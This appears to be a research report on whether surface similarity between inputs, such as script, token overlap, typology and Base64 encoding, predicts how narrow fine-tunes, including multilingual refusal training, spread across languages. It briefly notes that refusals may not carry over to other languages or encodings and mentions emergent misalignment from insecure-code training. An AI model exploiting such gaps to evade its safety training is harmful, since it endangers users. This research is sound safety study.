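# Can surface-form similarity predict where a narrow fine-tune will generalize?

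## What a narrow fine-tune is, and what it means to predict its spread

Fine-tuning means further training a language model that already works. A developer collects examples of a behaviour the model lacks and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the behaviour appears. A narrow fine-tune uses only one kind of example, such as refusals of harmful requests in English. But the same weights handle every input, so the fine-tune also changes how the model responds to text unlike the examples, such as requests in Latvian or Morse code. The spread of the fine-tune is the change on these other inputs.

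Developers have practical reasons to want to predict how a narrow fine-tune will spread. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, point out that aligning a model in each language separately is costly and often impractical. A developer who trains refusals only in English is therefore relying on them to spread to every other language the model can read, while one who corrects a single fact usually wants the change to leave other facts alone. The easiest way to predict the spread in both cases would be to compare how the inputs look. For example, Spanish shares an alphabet and many word pieces with Portuguese but almost nothing in writing with Korean, so training in Spanish might carry over to Portuguese but not to Korean.

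### From pretraining to a narrow fine-tune

Language models read text as tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or single characters. In pretraining, the model works through a vast body of text, and its weights shift so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the loss, the quantity that training drives down, in a form equivalent to this:

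loss(θ) = −E( Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ ; θ) )

Here θ stands for the weights, xₜ for the token at position t, and E for the average over the training text. Leading models pretrain on tens of trillions of tokens, according to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*. Languages get very unequal shares of this text. A language's resource level is how much text in that language the model saw, which is high for English and low for Latvian.

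A model that has only been pretrained does little besides continue text. In Lambert's example, it may follow "What is the capital of France?" with a question about the capital of Germany. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to answer instead. Each training example pairs a prompt with a good answer, and the loss is the same as in pretraining, except that developers usually compute it only on the answer tokens. The prompt then serves only as context. Training raises the probability of that answer after that prompt, but no term in the loss specifies how this change should spread to other prompts.

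Preference tuning works from comparisons between answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, replaced an elaborate reinforcement-learning procedure with a single loss, and the method (DPO for short) is now a common choice for safety experiments. For each prompt x the data hold a preferred answer y⁺ and a dispreferred answer y⁻. The loss on one such pair is

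−log σ( β log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) )

where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ the probability under a frozen copy from before the training, σ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β a setting for how closely to hold the model to the copy. Each update pushes the preferred answer up relative to the dispreferred one, hardest on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. Only the gap counts. Both probabilities can fall, provided the dispreferred one falls further, and Lambert mentions a suspicion among researchers that the lost probability goes to answers nobody put in the training data.

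Real pipelines run these steps in sequence. The recipes for the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models use supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). Lambert describes several recent recipes that instead train a handful of specialist models and then merge their skills into one. A narrow fine-tune comes after all this training and uses the same methods on a much smaller scale.

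A narrow fine-tune often also uses a low-rank adapter. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes each pretrained weight matrix W₀ and trains only the adapter BA, the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer uses W₀ + BA. Suppose W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, the adapter holds 65,536 numbers, a 256th as many. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. Thinking Machines gives the intuition that storing what a model learns from a megabit or a gigabit of training data should not take a terabit of weights.

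The adapter formula also shows why a fine-tune spreads. When an input reaches the layer as a vector x, the adapter adds BAx to the layer's output, whether or not the input was a training example. The output stays the same or nearly the same only when BAx is at or near zero. Two inputs whose text looks nothing alike may still reach the layer as similar vectors.

### Four kinds of narrow training

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Krasnodębska and colleagues do this with DPO. Each prompt is a harmful request in one of 12 European languages, the preferred answer is always a refusal, and the dispreferred answer complies.

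Detoxification makes a model less likely to produce insults or hate, even when the prompt is only the harmless first half of a sentence. Detoxification and refusal training both count as safety training, but a refusal is one recognizable kind of response, whereas a civil continuation can be almost any text. There is no obvious reason to expect the two to generalize in the same way.

A knowledge edit is a small, targeted change to a model's weights meant to alter one fact, such as who runs a certain company. Some methods take ordinary training steps and others compute the change directly, so "fine-tune" is a slightly loose term. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues note in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* that modern editing methods are judged on both success, meaning that the new fact takes hold, and locality, meaning that unrelated behaviour stays the same. Language complicates this, because someone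 who edits the fact in English presumably wants it to change in French too, but does not want to change the model's answers about who runs the company's competitors.

Finally, researchers sometimes deliberately train a model on harmful examples, such as insecure code or dangerous medical advice, to find out what else changes. This work produced the best-known surprise in the area, emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on insecure code starts to behave harmfully in conversations unrelated to code.

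### Spread as a before-and-after difference

To measure spread, one needs a training condition A, a test distribution B (the pool from which the test inputs come), and a score. Then

spread(A→B) = score on B after training on A − score on B before it.

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, push a model towards one trait, such as cooperation, and define spillover as every other trait's score afterwards minus its baseline. Awasthi and colleagues use an unsigned measure, half the average squared change in the model's output over the test distribution. This works for a theorem but is less useful to a safety team, because it doesn't show whether the model changed for better or worse.

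For refusal training the usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully. Lower is safer, so refusal training that spreads well gives a negative difference. The rate depends on the labelling method. Krasnodębska and colleagues have two classifier models label every response and a third settle disagreements. ASR can also make a model look safer than it is, because a model that misunderstands a Latvian request and replies with harmless nonsense scores as safe. Krasnodębska and colleagues argue that ASR alone is not enough across languages, and also record how often the model answers in the language of the question.

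The scale used to measure change can determine whether a distance measure looks good or useless. For example, if ASR drops from 60% to 6% in one language and from 10% to 1% in another, the first drop is six times as large in percentage points, but both are 90% reductions. Hunter and colleagues convert their scores to log-odds so that changes near the ends of the scale are not compressed, which is reasonable but not the only option.

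Two other factors can affect the measured spread between A and B. First, almost any fine-tuning may shift a model somewhat, whatever the examples teach, so Hunter and colleagues also train on neutral data designed to bring out no particular trait. Second, spread depends on how well the model learned the trained behaviour. A model that barely learned to refuse in English will show little change in Latvian, regardless of the distance between the two. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by plotting how often a trained behaviour, such as unsafe advice, appears outside the training domain against how often it appears inside. The slope gives the spread per unit of learning, which is fairer to compare across pairs than the raw rate outside.

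### The surface-similarity hypothesis

Surface distance is any measure of how different two inputs look that ignores what they mean to the model. Candidates include script, shared tokens, grammatical type and encoding. The surface-similarity hypothesis is the claim that spread falls steadily as surface distance from the training inputs grows. It rests on three premises:

1. Anyone can place inputs at a distance from each other without looking inside the model.
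2. Spread falls as that distance grows.
3. It falls in much the same way whatever behaviour the fine-tune taught.

In symbols, the size of spread(A→B) is roughly g(d(A, B)), where d is the distance and g is a decreasing function that is the same for every behaviour.

Lambert describes instruction tuning as training the model to predict the next token when the preceding text is close to examples it has seen, so it is reasonable to expect less effect when the text is far from them. Awasthi and colleagues state the same expectation, for inputs in general, as the natural alternative to their own theory.

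Each premise can fail without the others. One can always compute some distance, but if different distances put the same languages in different orders, the hypothesis makes no definite forecast until someone picks one. That choice includes deciding how to treat the chat template. Chat models receive every request inside a template of fixed marker tokens, so a Korean prompt and an English one always share some tokens, and a researcher has to decide whether those count. If spread doesn't fall with distance, distance can't be used to forecast it. If spread falls with distance for refusals but not for edited facts, distance may still be useful, but someone has to measure the curve afresh for each behaviour, so the forecast saves much less work.

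Three rival predictors don't use surface form. The first is similarity of representations, which predicts that training on one input will affect another if both produce similar activations (the numbers passed between the model's layers). The second is gradient overlap, the extent to which the weight change that fits one input also changes the output on another. The third is shared task, which predicts that training will carry over between inputs that call for the same task, however differently they are written.

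### What would count as predicting it

The natural thing to predict is a transfer matrix, a table with a row for each training condition, a column for each test condition and the measured result in each cell. The diagonal cells, where the training and test conditions match, show whether the model learned what it was trained on, and the other cells show whether the training's effects spread to other conditions.

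A forecast must be made before the training run, or at least without using its results. Someone looking at a finished matrix can easily notice that Polish and Czech behave alike and credit Slavic grammar. Hunter and colleagues guard against this in one of their tests by asking a language model for its forecasts without showing it any experimental results.

The forecast also has to work on pairs that played no part in building it. A matrix for 12 languages has 132 off-diagonal cells, but they come from only 12 training runs, and all the cells in a row share one run. If a few cells are hidden at random, their values can mostly be predicted from the remaining cells in the same rows and columns. A stricter test leaves out whole languages or whole models. For example, Mukherjee and colleagues fit their line on all models but one and then predict the one they left out.

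A surface distance must also predict spread better than simple baselines to be useful. For languages, the obvious baseline is resource level. English is close to many European languages in script and vocabulary and also has the most pretraining text, so a distance may score well only because it tracks resource level. Hunter and colleagues use another baseline, called drift, which predicts the spread from A to B as the average spread onto B from all the other training conditions. Drift ignores A, so a distance that predicts no better has no information specific to the pair and only identifies the test inputs on which the model's behavior changes easily.

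Hunter and colleagues score their forecasts by Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 through 0 (no relation) to 1 (the same order). A ranking is enough to decide which languages to test first, but not to justify releasing a model untested in any of them, because a forecast can order the languages perfectly and still be badly wrong about how many harmful answers to expect in the worst one.

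Most surface distances are symmetric, meaning English is as far from Latvian as Latvian is from English. So on distance alone, training a model in English should change its Latvian as much as training it in Latvian changes its English. A researcher can predict unequal effects by adding separate terms for the training language and the test language, but the difference then comes from those terms, not from the distance. A few surface measures are directional. For example, the share of Latvian tokens that also appear in English text can differ from the share of English tokens that also appear in Latvian text. Distances based on word order or case marking are usually symmetric.

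## Ways to measure how different two inputs look

The simplest surface distance is script. It is 0 when two texts use the same writing system and 1 when they don't, and a few lines of code can compute it because the Unicode standard lists a script for almost every letter. Script is a property of the text rather than the language, since Serbian, Malay and Punjabi speakers each write their language in two scripts, according to *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets* (2025). A 0-or-1 measure can't handle ordinary Japanese text, which combines four scripts. The measure is also very coarse, because it puts English as close to Vietnamese as to Dutch.

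### Token overlap

Token overlap has finer grades. A researcher runs a tokenizer over text in each language, collects the distinct tokens that appear, and computes the Jaccard similarity of the two sets A and B, which is the number of shared tokens divided by the number of distinct tokens in both sets together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Jaccard similarity, J, ranges from 0 to 1, and 1 − J serves as a distance. Suppose a tokenizer produces {la, casa, es, muy, grande} from a Spanish sentence and {a, casa, é, muito, grande} from its Portuguese translation. The sets share two tokens, "casa" and "grande", and together contain eight distinct tokens, so J = 2/8 = 0.25.

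*Choosing Transfer Languages for Cross-Lingual Learning* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2019) divides by |A| + |B| instead of |A ∪ B|, which gives 2/10 = 0.2 here. This measure equals J/(1 + J), so it ranks pairs in the same order as J, but the two scores aren't directly comparable. Two identical sets score 0.5 on this measure and 1 on J.

Plain Jaccard similarity has several known faults, which Zhang, Jencks and colleagues (2026), in *One Form to Transfer Them All*, list. A token that turns up once counts as much as the commonest word, shared punctuation inflates the score, a stray English phrase on a Spanish page adds false matches, and a larger body of text contains more distinct tokens. They remove punctuation and mixed-language lines, sample the same number of tokens from each language, and weight each token by how often it occurs:

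J_w(A, B) = Σₜ min(c_A(t), c_B(t)) / Σₜ max(c_A(t), c_B(t))

where c_A(t) is the number of times token t occurs in A. Now suppose the Spanish text has ten tokens (la 4, casa 2, es 2, muy 1, grande 1) and so does the Portuguese (a 4, casa 1, é 2, muito 1, grande 2). The minima add up to 2 and the maxima to 18, so J_w is about 0.11, less than half the unweighted score. The drop comes from the most frequent words, which the two languages spell differently.

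Weighted scores are low even for languages with a lot in common. Zhang and colleagues measure 0.149 for English and Spanish. Neither version accounts for meaning. For example, "pie" counts as shared between English and Spanish, although the Spanish word means "foot". *False Friends Are Not Foes* (2025) therefore separates shared tokens with similar meanings from those with different meanings.

### Tokens per word

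Tokens per word, or fertility, is the number of tokens in a text divided by the number of words. A high figure is a sign that the tokenizer works poorly, breaking words into fragments that carry little meaning on their own. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) ran thirteen released tokenizers on the same Nepali text. GPT-2's tokenizer averaged 10.97 tokens per word, GPT-4o's averaged 2.32, and that of IndicBERTv2, a model for Indian languages, averaged 1.58. On the English version, all thirteen averaged between 1.2 and 1.6.

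Regmi and colleagues traced Nepali's high number of tokens per word to a rule for splitting text, rather than to the usual explanation that the tokenizer's training text included too little of the language. Many tokenizers first cut text into words using a rule, inherited from GPT-2, that treats a word as an unbroken run of letters. Unicode classes Nepali vowel signs as marks, not letters, so the rule cuts at every vowel sign, and later steps can't rejoin the pieces. It splits the word "nepālī" into six pieces, for example. Raising the Nepali share of a tokenizer's training text from 5% to 95% changed its tokens per word by only 1.7% under this rule, compared with 33.9% under a corrected one.

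Tokens per word is an awkward measure of distance. It describes one text, so a researcher has to take the difference or ratio of two values, and two languages with nothing in common can easily have the same value. It also has no clear meaning for Thai or Chinese, which don't put spaces between words.

### Distances from language databases

For grammar, ancestry and location, researchers usually look languages up in URIEL, a database that describes thousands of languages as lists of numbers, through a tool called lang2vec. Khan, Shipton and colleagues (2024), in *URIEL+*, released an enlarged version with corrected distance calculations. It supplies three kinds of distance:

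- Geographic distance is the shortest distance over the Earth's surface between the places where the two languages are spoken, divided by the greatest possible, which is halfway round the globe.
- Genealogical distance compares the languages' positions in a family tree, which the database stores as a list of the families and subfamilies each belongs to.
- Typological distance compares lists of yes-or-no features, such as whether the verb comes before the object. Rice, Marashian and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling the Influence of Typology, Data and Model Architecture*, use URIEL lists with 104 features for syntax, 28 for phonology and 158 for the inventory of sounds.

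Geography and ancestry are indirect measures of how similar two languages look in text, because neighbouring languages borrow words from each other and related languages inherit the same ones.

Two formulas for comparing the lists u and v are in use:

cosine distance = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

angular distance = (2/π) arccos( (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) )

If each language has three of the listed features and they share two, the fraction in both formulas is 2/3, which gives a cosine distance of 0.33 and an angular distance of 0.54. In *A Reproducibility Study on Quantifying Language Similarity*, Toossi, Huai and colleagues (2024) found that URIEL's documentation gives one formula and lang2vec's gives the other. They recomputed the published values and concluded that the original database almost certainly uses the angular formula.

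They also worked out how URIEL treats missing data. A missing feature becomes a 0, the same value as a feature the language is known to lack, and an empty list becomes a row of 1s. About 31% of the languages had no typological features recorded, so any two of them came out as identical. URIEL also made some similar languages look far apart. Linguists often treat Croatian and Serbian as one language, yet Khan and colleagues report that URIEL put their typological distance at 0.90 out of 1. In URIEL+, the new version, it is 0.00. If two languages have no recorded features in common, the user must choose a method for estimating missing values before URIEL+ will compute a distance. The results depend heavily on those estimates, since 87% of the values are still missing.

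Ng, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Modality Matching Matters*, criticize the distances in URIEL+ too. The database places each language at a single point, so English sits near London although most of its speakers live elsewhere. Its ancestry lists give German's close tie to English the same weight as its remote tie to Hindi. It also counts related word-order features as independent, which exaggerates some differences. Ng and colleagues replace the single point with the spread of a language's speakers, embed the family tree in a curved space that preserves its branching, group correlated features, and offer a weighted average of all three distances. A study that reports "typological distance" therefore needs to name both the database version and the formula.

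### Encodings

An encoding changes every character of a text by a fixed rule and leaves the message recoverable. *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006) specifies one such encoding, Base64, as an internet standard. Base64 takes three bytes (eight-bit units) at a time, splits their 24 bits into four groups of six, and replaces each group with one of 64 characters: the upper- and lower-case Latin letters, the ten digits, "+" and "/". For example, "foobar" becomes "Zm9vYmFy". An input of n bytes becomes 4⌈n/3⌉ characters, with "=" filling any gap at the end.

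Base64 encodes bytes in groups of three, so the code for a word depends on where the word starts. For example, "foo" alone is "Zm9v", but "afoo" is "YWZvbw==". Base16 (hexadecimal) replaces each byte separately with two characters, so "foo" is 666F6F wherever it appears. A reader or a model could learn hexadecimal words as fixed strings, while each word in Base64 has three possible forms. None of the distances above captures this difference. For encodings, researchers have to use script and token overlap, or compare something simpler such as length.

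### Five hard pairs

The measures disagree most about texts that are alike in some ways and completely different in others. The table labels each pair of texts as near or far on four of the measures. The labels are rough because all of these measures except script are matters of degree.

| Pair | Script | Token overlap | Tokens per word | Typology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish and Portuguese | near | near | near | near |
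| Hindi and Urdu | far | far | depends on tokenizer | near |
| Serbian in Latin and in Cyrillic letters | far | far | near | near |
| Hindi in its own script and romanized | far | far | depends on tokenizer | near |
| English and the same English in Base64 | near | far | undefined | near |

Only Spanish and Portuguese get the same label on every measure. Typological distance is labeled "near" in every row, so it can't distinguish these cases. It measures differences between languages, so it stays at zero when only the way a text is written changes.

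Hindi and Urdu speakers can understand each other, but Hindi uses the Devanagari script and Urdu a form of the Arabic one. Zhang and colleagues found that the pair's weighted overlap was 0.007 in the native scripts, 0.066 after software had converted both languages to Latin letters, and 0.243 in the phonetic alphabet. Romanization probably raised the overlap so little because Urdu spelling usually leaves out short vowels that Hindi spelling includes, so letter-by-letter conversion spells the same word differently. For English and Spanish, the overlap fell from 0.149 in ordinary spelling to 0.059 in the phonetic alphabet. English and Spanish therefore overlap more than Hindi and Urdu in written tokens but much less in phonetic ones.

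This reversal weakens the first premise of the surface-similarity hypothesis, that anyone can measure the distance between two inputs from outside the model. Which pair is closer depends on the measure, and nothing in the texts determines which measure to use.

Script can be a poor measure of similarity. Judged by script alone, a Hindi sentence written in Latin letters is different from the original and similar to English, even though it shares few words and little grammar with English.

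Serbian is the cleanest test of script alone. Karne (2026) points out in *One Language, Two Scripts* that a fixed mapping converts Serbian text from Latin to Cyrillic and back without loss, so the words, grammar and meaning stay the same. Under the tokenizer for Google's Gemma models, the two versions of a sentence share no tokens, but their token counts differ by only one or two on average. Hindi and Urdu isolate script less well because their formal vocabularies differ and their scripts have no such exact mapping.

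The two inputs in the Base64 pair, by contrast, share a script and a message but almost no tokens. Tokens per word is not a usable measure here, because Base64 also encodes the spaces and so turns a whole sentence into a single "word".

### Measures that depend on the tokenizer

Script, encoding and word overlap depend only on the text. Lin and colleagues compute word overlap with the same formula as token overlap, but on whole words. The database distances require only the names of the two languages. Token overlap and tokens per word require both the text and a tokenizer, and their values change with the tokenizer even if the text stays the same. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026), which compares recent models in the languages of the European Union, cites Anthropic's statement that Claude models from Opus 4.7 on use roughly 30% more tokens than earlier ones for the same text.

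A tokenizer is part of the model, and developers build it from a sample of text by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces into one token. As a result, common words in common languages become single tokens, while other words stay split into pieces. The tokenizer of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has the corrected rule for vowel signs but still needs 4.29 tokens per Nepali word, which Regmi and colleagues attribute to the small amount of Devanagari in its training text. Tokens per word therefore already includes some information about the text the model's developers used.

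Fragments can also create false similarity. Many tokenizers fall back on single bytes for text they handle badly, and different scripts use many of the same byte values. Two rare languages with no letters in common may then share tokens because the tokenizer has split both into bytes.

These measures still take much less computation than inspecting a model's activations, and anyone can compute them for an open model. For a closed model, it may be possible to compute only one of them. Claude Opus 4.8 has no public tokenizer, so *Language Equality has a Price* uses an Anthropic service that returns the number of tokens in a text. That number is enough to calculate tokens per word but not token overlap, which requires knowing which tokens each text contains.

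### Why resource level is not a surface distance

Resource level is how much of a language a model's pretraining data contains, whereas surface distance is how different two inputs look. Doubling the Latvian in the pretraining data would raise Latvian's resource level but wouldn't change how different a Latvian sentence looks from an English one.

Tokenization differences and typological differences between languages are hard to separate in practice. Languages with little text tend to get more tokens per word, because tokenizers merge the most frequent sequences. Their entries in typological databases also have more gaps, and the original URIEL counted each gap as an absent feature, so missing documentation could look like a difference in grammar. English has mostly whole-word tokens and a full database entry.

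Ebrahimi, Wiemerslage and von der Wense (2025) explain in *Model-Based Ranking of Source Languages for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer* why surface similarity between two languages may not predict whether training in one helps with the other. If a model has enough data in both, training may transfer even if the languages share no words and have different word orders. With too little data, it may not transfer even between languages that look almost the same, because the model represents one of them poorly.

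Researchers therefore enter resources and surface form as separate variables. Lin and colleagues list the size of each training set beside the distances. Harmsen, Garst and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies*, use the number of Wikipedia articles in a language as a stand-in for resource level. In one analysis, they first fit transfer using article counts, script, ancestry and geography, then measure how much of the remainder typology explains. This isolates typology but doesn't separate resources from surface form, because script is grouped with article counts. Testing script would need a different design.

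The amount of training data can also differ between two ways of writing the same language. Models are trained on far more ordinary English than Base64-encoded English, and they may be trained on much more Hindi in Devanagari than in Latin letters, or the reverse. If refusals learned in ordinary English don't carry over to Base64, the different appearance or the shortage of examples could be the cause. Serbian comes closest to separating these causes because, as Karne notes, people use its two scripts about equally often in everyday life. If training in one Serbian script doesn't carry over to the other, a shortage of data is a much less likely explanation.

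## Do these distances predict transfer between languages on ordinary tasks?

Surface distance is most likely to predict transfer between languages, which researchers were studying years before anyone asked how refusals spread. In a typical experiment, a researcher fine-tunes a multilingual model on a task in one language (the source) and tests it on the same task in another (the target), without training examples in the target language. Most of these experiments use two small models from 2018 to 2020, multilingual BERT (mBERT) and XLM-R, each pretrained on about 100 languages. Neither model can do the task before fine-tuning, because the layer that outputs the labels is untrained, so the target-language score afterwards is nearly a direct measure of how much the fine-tuning spread.

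### The early disagreement over shared tokens

Pires and colleagues, in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* (2019), fine-tuned models to pick out names in text and compared the results for every pair of 16 languages. The scores of a BERT model pretrained only on English depended directly on token overlap, and were near zero when the two languages used different scripts. Multilingual BERT's scores were flat over a wide range of overlaps, and stayed between 40% and 70% even for pairs with almost no shared tokens. But the same year, Wu and Dredze found that transfer was better between languages that shared more tokens. Karthikeyan K and colleagues then concluded from experiments with artificial languages that overlap has a negligible effect, as *Revisiting the Primacy of English in Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer* (2021) recounts.

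These results may not conflict, because languages that share tokens are often related and alike in other ways. *Zero-shot Dependency Parsing with Pre-trained Multilingual Sentence Representations* (2019) reports a correlation between overlap and accuracy for test languages that have a relative among the training languages, such as Urdu, which is related to Hindi. It finds no correlation for languages from other families. *When is BERT Multilingual?* (2021) separates shared tokens from other similarities by pairing each language with an artificial copy that has the same word order but no tokens in common. Fine-tuning on the original language worked about as well for the copy as fine-tuning on the copy itself. So transfer doesn't require shared tokens, at least when word order is identical, but shared tokens can still indicate other similarities that help transfer.

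### Choosing a source language

More recent studies are about choosing a source language for a given target. Rice and colleagues fine-tuned mBERT and XLM-R on part-of-speech tagging (labeling words as nouns, verbs and so on) in 18 source languages, using 2,000 sentences from each so that training set size couldn't affect the comparison. They then trained a program on the results to rank source languages, and tested it on target languages left out of its training. Their score compares the predicted five best sources with the actual five best, and is 1 when the two lists match exactly.

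For XLM-R, distances from the URIEL database scored 0.64 on their own and 0.76 with word overlap and measures of vocabulary diversity added. The best version scored 0.83, using grammatical features from Grambank, a newer database with fewer gaps. For mBERT, every version scored between 0.63 and 0.69. Genealogical distance contributed more than twice as much as word overlap to the rankings for both models. Word overlap contributed the most by a wide margin in an older kind of network with no multilingual pretraining, which fits the contrast between the two versions of BERT. The third most useful feature for mBERT and XLM-R was the number of distinct words in the source text divided by its total number of words, which is not a distance because it is the same for every target.

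*Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Blaschke, Fedzechkina and ter Hoeve, 2025) covers 263 languages from 33 families. One of its tasks is parsing, which means working out which word in a sentence depends on which. Choosing the source language with the most similar syntax gave a parsing score that was, on average, 7 percentage points below the score from the best available source. Choosing the one with the most training data gave a score 21 points below. Trying the three sources with the most similar syntax and keeping the best one reduced the 7-point gap to 3 points.

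These results are useful for someone choosing a source. A developer who trains refusals in English has the opposite problem, because the source is fixed and the developer needs to know which targets it will transfer to. Differences in the targets' resource levels can distort a ranking of targets, a problem that doesn't arise when researchers rank sources for a single target.

### Predicting a whole transfer matrix

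A predictor of the full matrix has to handle both comparisons. Harmsen and colleagues attempt this with data from Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, who measured transfer in pretraining rather than fine-tuning. Suppose a model trained only on the target language reaches a certain loss after d tokens, and a model trained half on the source and half on the target needs n tokens to reach the same loss. The transfer score is then

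transfer(source→target) = 2 − n/d

The score is 0 if the source text neither helps nor hurts, since the mixed model then needs twice as many tokens as one trained only on the target language. Pairs that share a script averaged −0.23, and pairs that don't averaged −0.39. Longpre and colleagues measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest from related training runs.

Harmsen and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict transfer between 24 languages from 387 typological features of each. When one language in a pair was absent from the training data, the predictions had a correlation of 0.71 with the transfer scores. When both were absent, the correlation fell to about 0.41. This lower correlation also depended heavily on which languages were included. Adding three more languages raised it to 0.51, but adding a fourth, Central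 Kurdish, for which Grambank records only 8% of the features, reduced it to −0.01.

Simple distances did much worse on the same data, even with one language of each pair known:

| Predictor | Correlation with transfer |
|---|---|
| Typological similarity as a single number | 0.04 |
| Six URIEL distances combined | 0.10 |
| Word overlap | 0.14 |
| Token overlap | 0.22 |
| Overlap of short character sequences | 0.23 |
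| Full typological features, random forest | 0.71 |

A distance gives one number per pair, whereas the forest receives a full description of both languages. It can therefore learn that some languages are poor sources for nearly every target, as Mandarin and Pashto are in this matrix, without learning how the two languages in a pair resemble each other. This would explain why the forest does so much better when its training data includes one of the two languages. A control model given only five facts about each language (script, family, branch, region and number of Wikipedia articles) supports this reading. It reached 0.62, and 24 languages are too few to confirm that it differs from the typological forest. When Harmsen and colleagues chose the settings again inside each training fold, which is the fairer procedure, the two models scored 0.58 and 0.57.

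They also tested whether the forest had learned only which families or scripts do well, by leaving out one family or script at a time. For example, the forest trains without any pair that involves an Austronesian language, then predicts those pairs. The average correlation was 0.73 with families left out and 0.78 with scripts left out, no lower than for the same pairs in the ordinary test. But several groups, such as Greek, contain only one language, so leaving out the group is no harder than leaving out the language. When the Latin script was left out, the correlation fell from 0.69 to 0.60, and for the Arabic script it fell from 0.68 to 0.46. Typology seems to add some information beyond script and family, but this is better evidence for detailed language profiles than for any distance.

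### How resource level can pass for distance

Holding out whole language families when fitting a predictor doesn't rule out resource level as the explanation, since its predictions may still depend on how much text a language has. Many languages that resemble English also have a lot of pretraining text, and a model tends to do better on languages with more text, whichever language it was fine-tuned in. These languages therefore score well after fine-tuning in English even if the resemblance contributes nothing.

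The usual remedy is a partial correlation, which measures how far two quantities move together once a third has accounted for what it can. With S for similarity, T for transfer and R for resource level, it is

r(S,T | R) = ( r(S,T) − r(S,R) · r(T,R) ) / √( (1 − r(S,R)²)(1 − r(T,R)²) )

Suppose similarity has a correlation of 0.5 with transfer, and resource level has a correlation of 0.7 with both. Controlling for resource level, the partial correlation between similarity and transfer is 0.01/0.51, or about 0.02. If similarity and resource level have a correlation of only 0.3, the partial correlation is 0.43. The same raw correlation can therefore nearly disappear or mostly remain after controlling for resource level, depending on which languages a study includes.

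The main task in *Multilinguality Does not Make Sense* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2025) is to decide whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, such as "date" in "went for a date" and "marked this date". The amount of pretraining text in the target language correlated strongly with accuracy on most of the datasets, though not on one of the largest. Syntactic similarity correlated with accuracy more weakly and less consistently. It was also highly correlated with the amount of pretraining text, so the two explanations overlap heavily in this case.

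Goworek and Dubossarsky also fine-tuned MuRIL, a model pretrained only on English and 16 Indian languages. Training it on French, German or even Chinese substantially improved its performance on Hindi, and Hindi gained the most whichever language they trained on. The distance between source and target does not easily explain this. Resource level doesn't fully explain it either, because MuRIL saw more English than Hindi in pretraining. They attribute Hindi's lead to the related Indian languages in the pretraining data, so similarity may still matter during pretraining.

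Yamauchi and Katsurai (2026), in *Improving Cross-Lingual Transfer for Sequential Sentence Classification in Research Papers*, fine-tuned four models to label each sentence of a scientific abstract as background, objective, method, result or conclusion, and tested 72 pairs of languages. Performance in the source language correlated with transfer at 0.49 to 0.86, depending on the model. When they controlled for that performance using partial correlations, linguistic similarity had no significant relationship with transfer in any of the four models. They did not control for resource level.

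Distance predicts transfer better on grammatical tasks. Blaschke and colleagues fitted a regression that gives each source and target language its own baseline, so a language that does well with every partner can't by itself make a distance seem predictive. The regression also accounts for whether mBERT was pretrained on the target language. Most of their similarity measures still helped to predict transfer, and two separate measures of grammatical similarity were among the best predictors for parsing. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses a similar regression to study how grammatical mechanisms carry over between languages. Typological distance was a strong predictor for every grammatical phenomenon tested, and for number and gender agreement it mattered more in larger models. However, the different kinds of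 similarity were generally correlated, so the effect of typology may partly reflect shared tokens or vocabulary.

None of these controls is complete. A partial correlation removes only what the chosen measure of resources captures, so a rough measure, such as the number of Wikipedia articles, removes only part of the effect of resources. If similarity and resources are almost perfectly correlated, no formula can separate their effects. A researcher would have to pretrain models on different amounts of data from the same languages, which takes a lot of compute.

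### Learning the format instead of the language

Sometimes fine-tuning in one language improves performance in another because the tasks in both languages require the same kind of answer. Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026), in *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, tested this on seven much larger models, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 4,800 multiple-choice reading questions in Arabic dialects, each answered with a single digit, then tested it on three other Semitic languages (Hebrew, Amharic and Maltese) and three unrelated languages (Japanese, Korean and French).

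Two open models from OpenAI, GPT-OSS-120B and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, improved greatly. GPT-OSS-120B's average accuracy rose from 45% to 79%, with gains of 44 points in Hebrew, 33 in French and 22 in Amharic. GPT-OSS-20B removed, on average, nearly the same share of its errors in the Semitic languages (56%) as in the unrelated ones (54%). It gained more points in the Semitic languages, 31 on average compared with 13, but this is weak evidence of transfer within the family, because the model already answered 82% of the French questions correctly and could gain at most 18 points there. GPT-OSS-120B removed a larger share of its errors in the unrelated languages (72%) than in the Semitic ones (55%).

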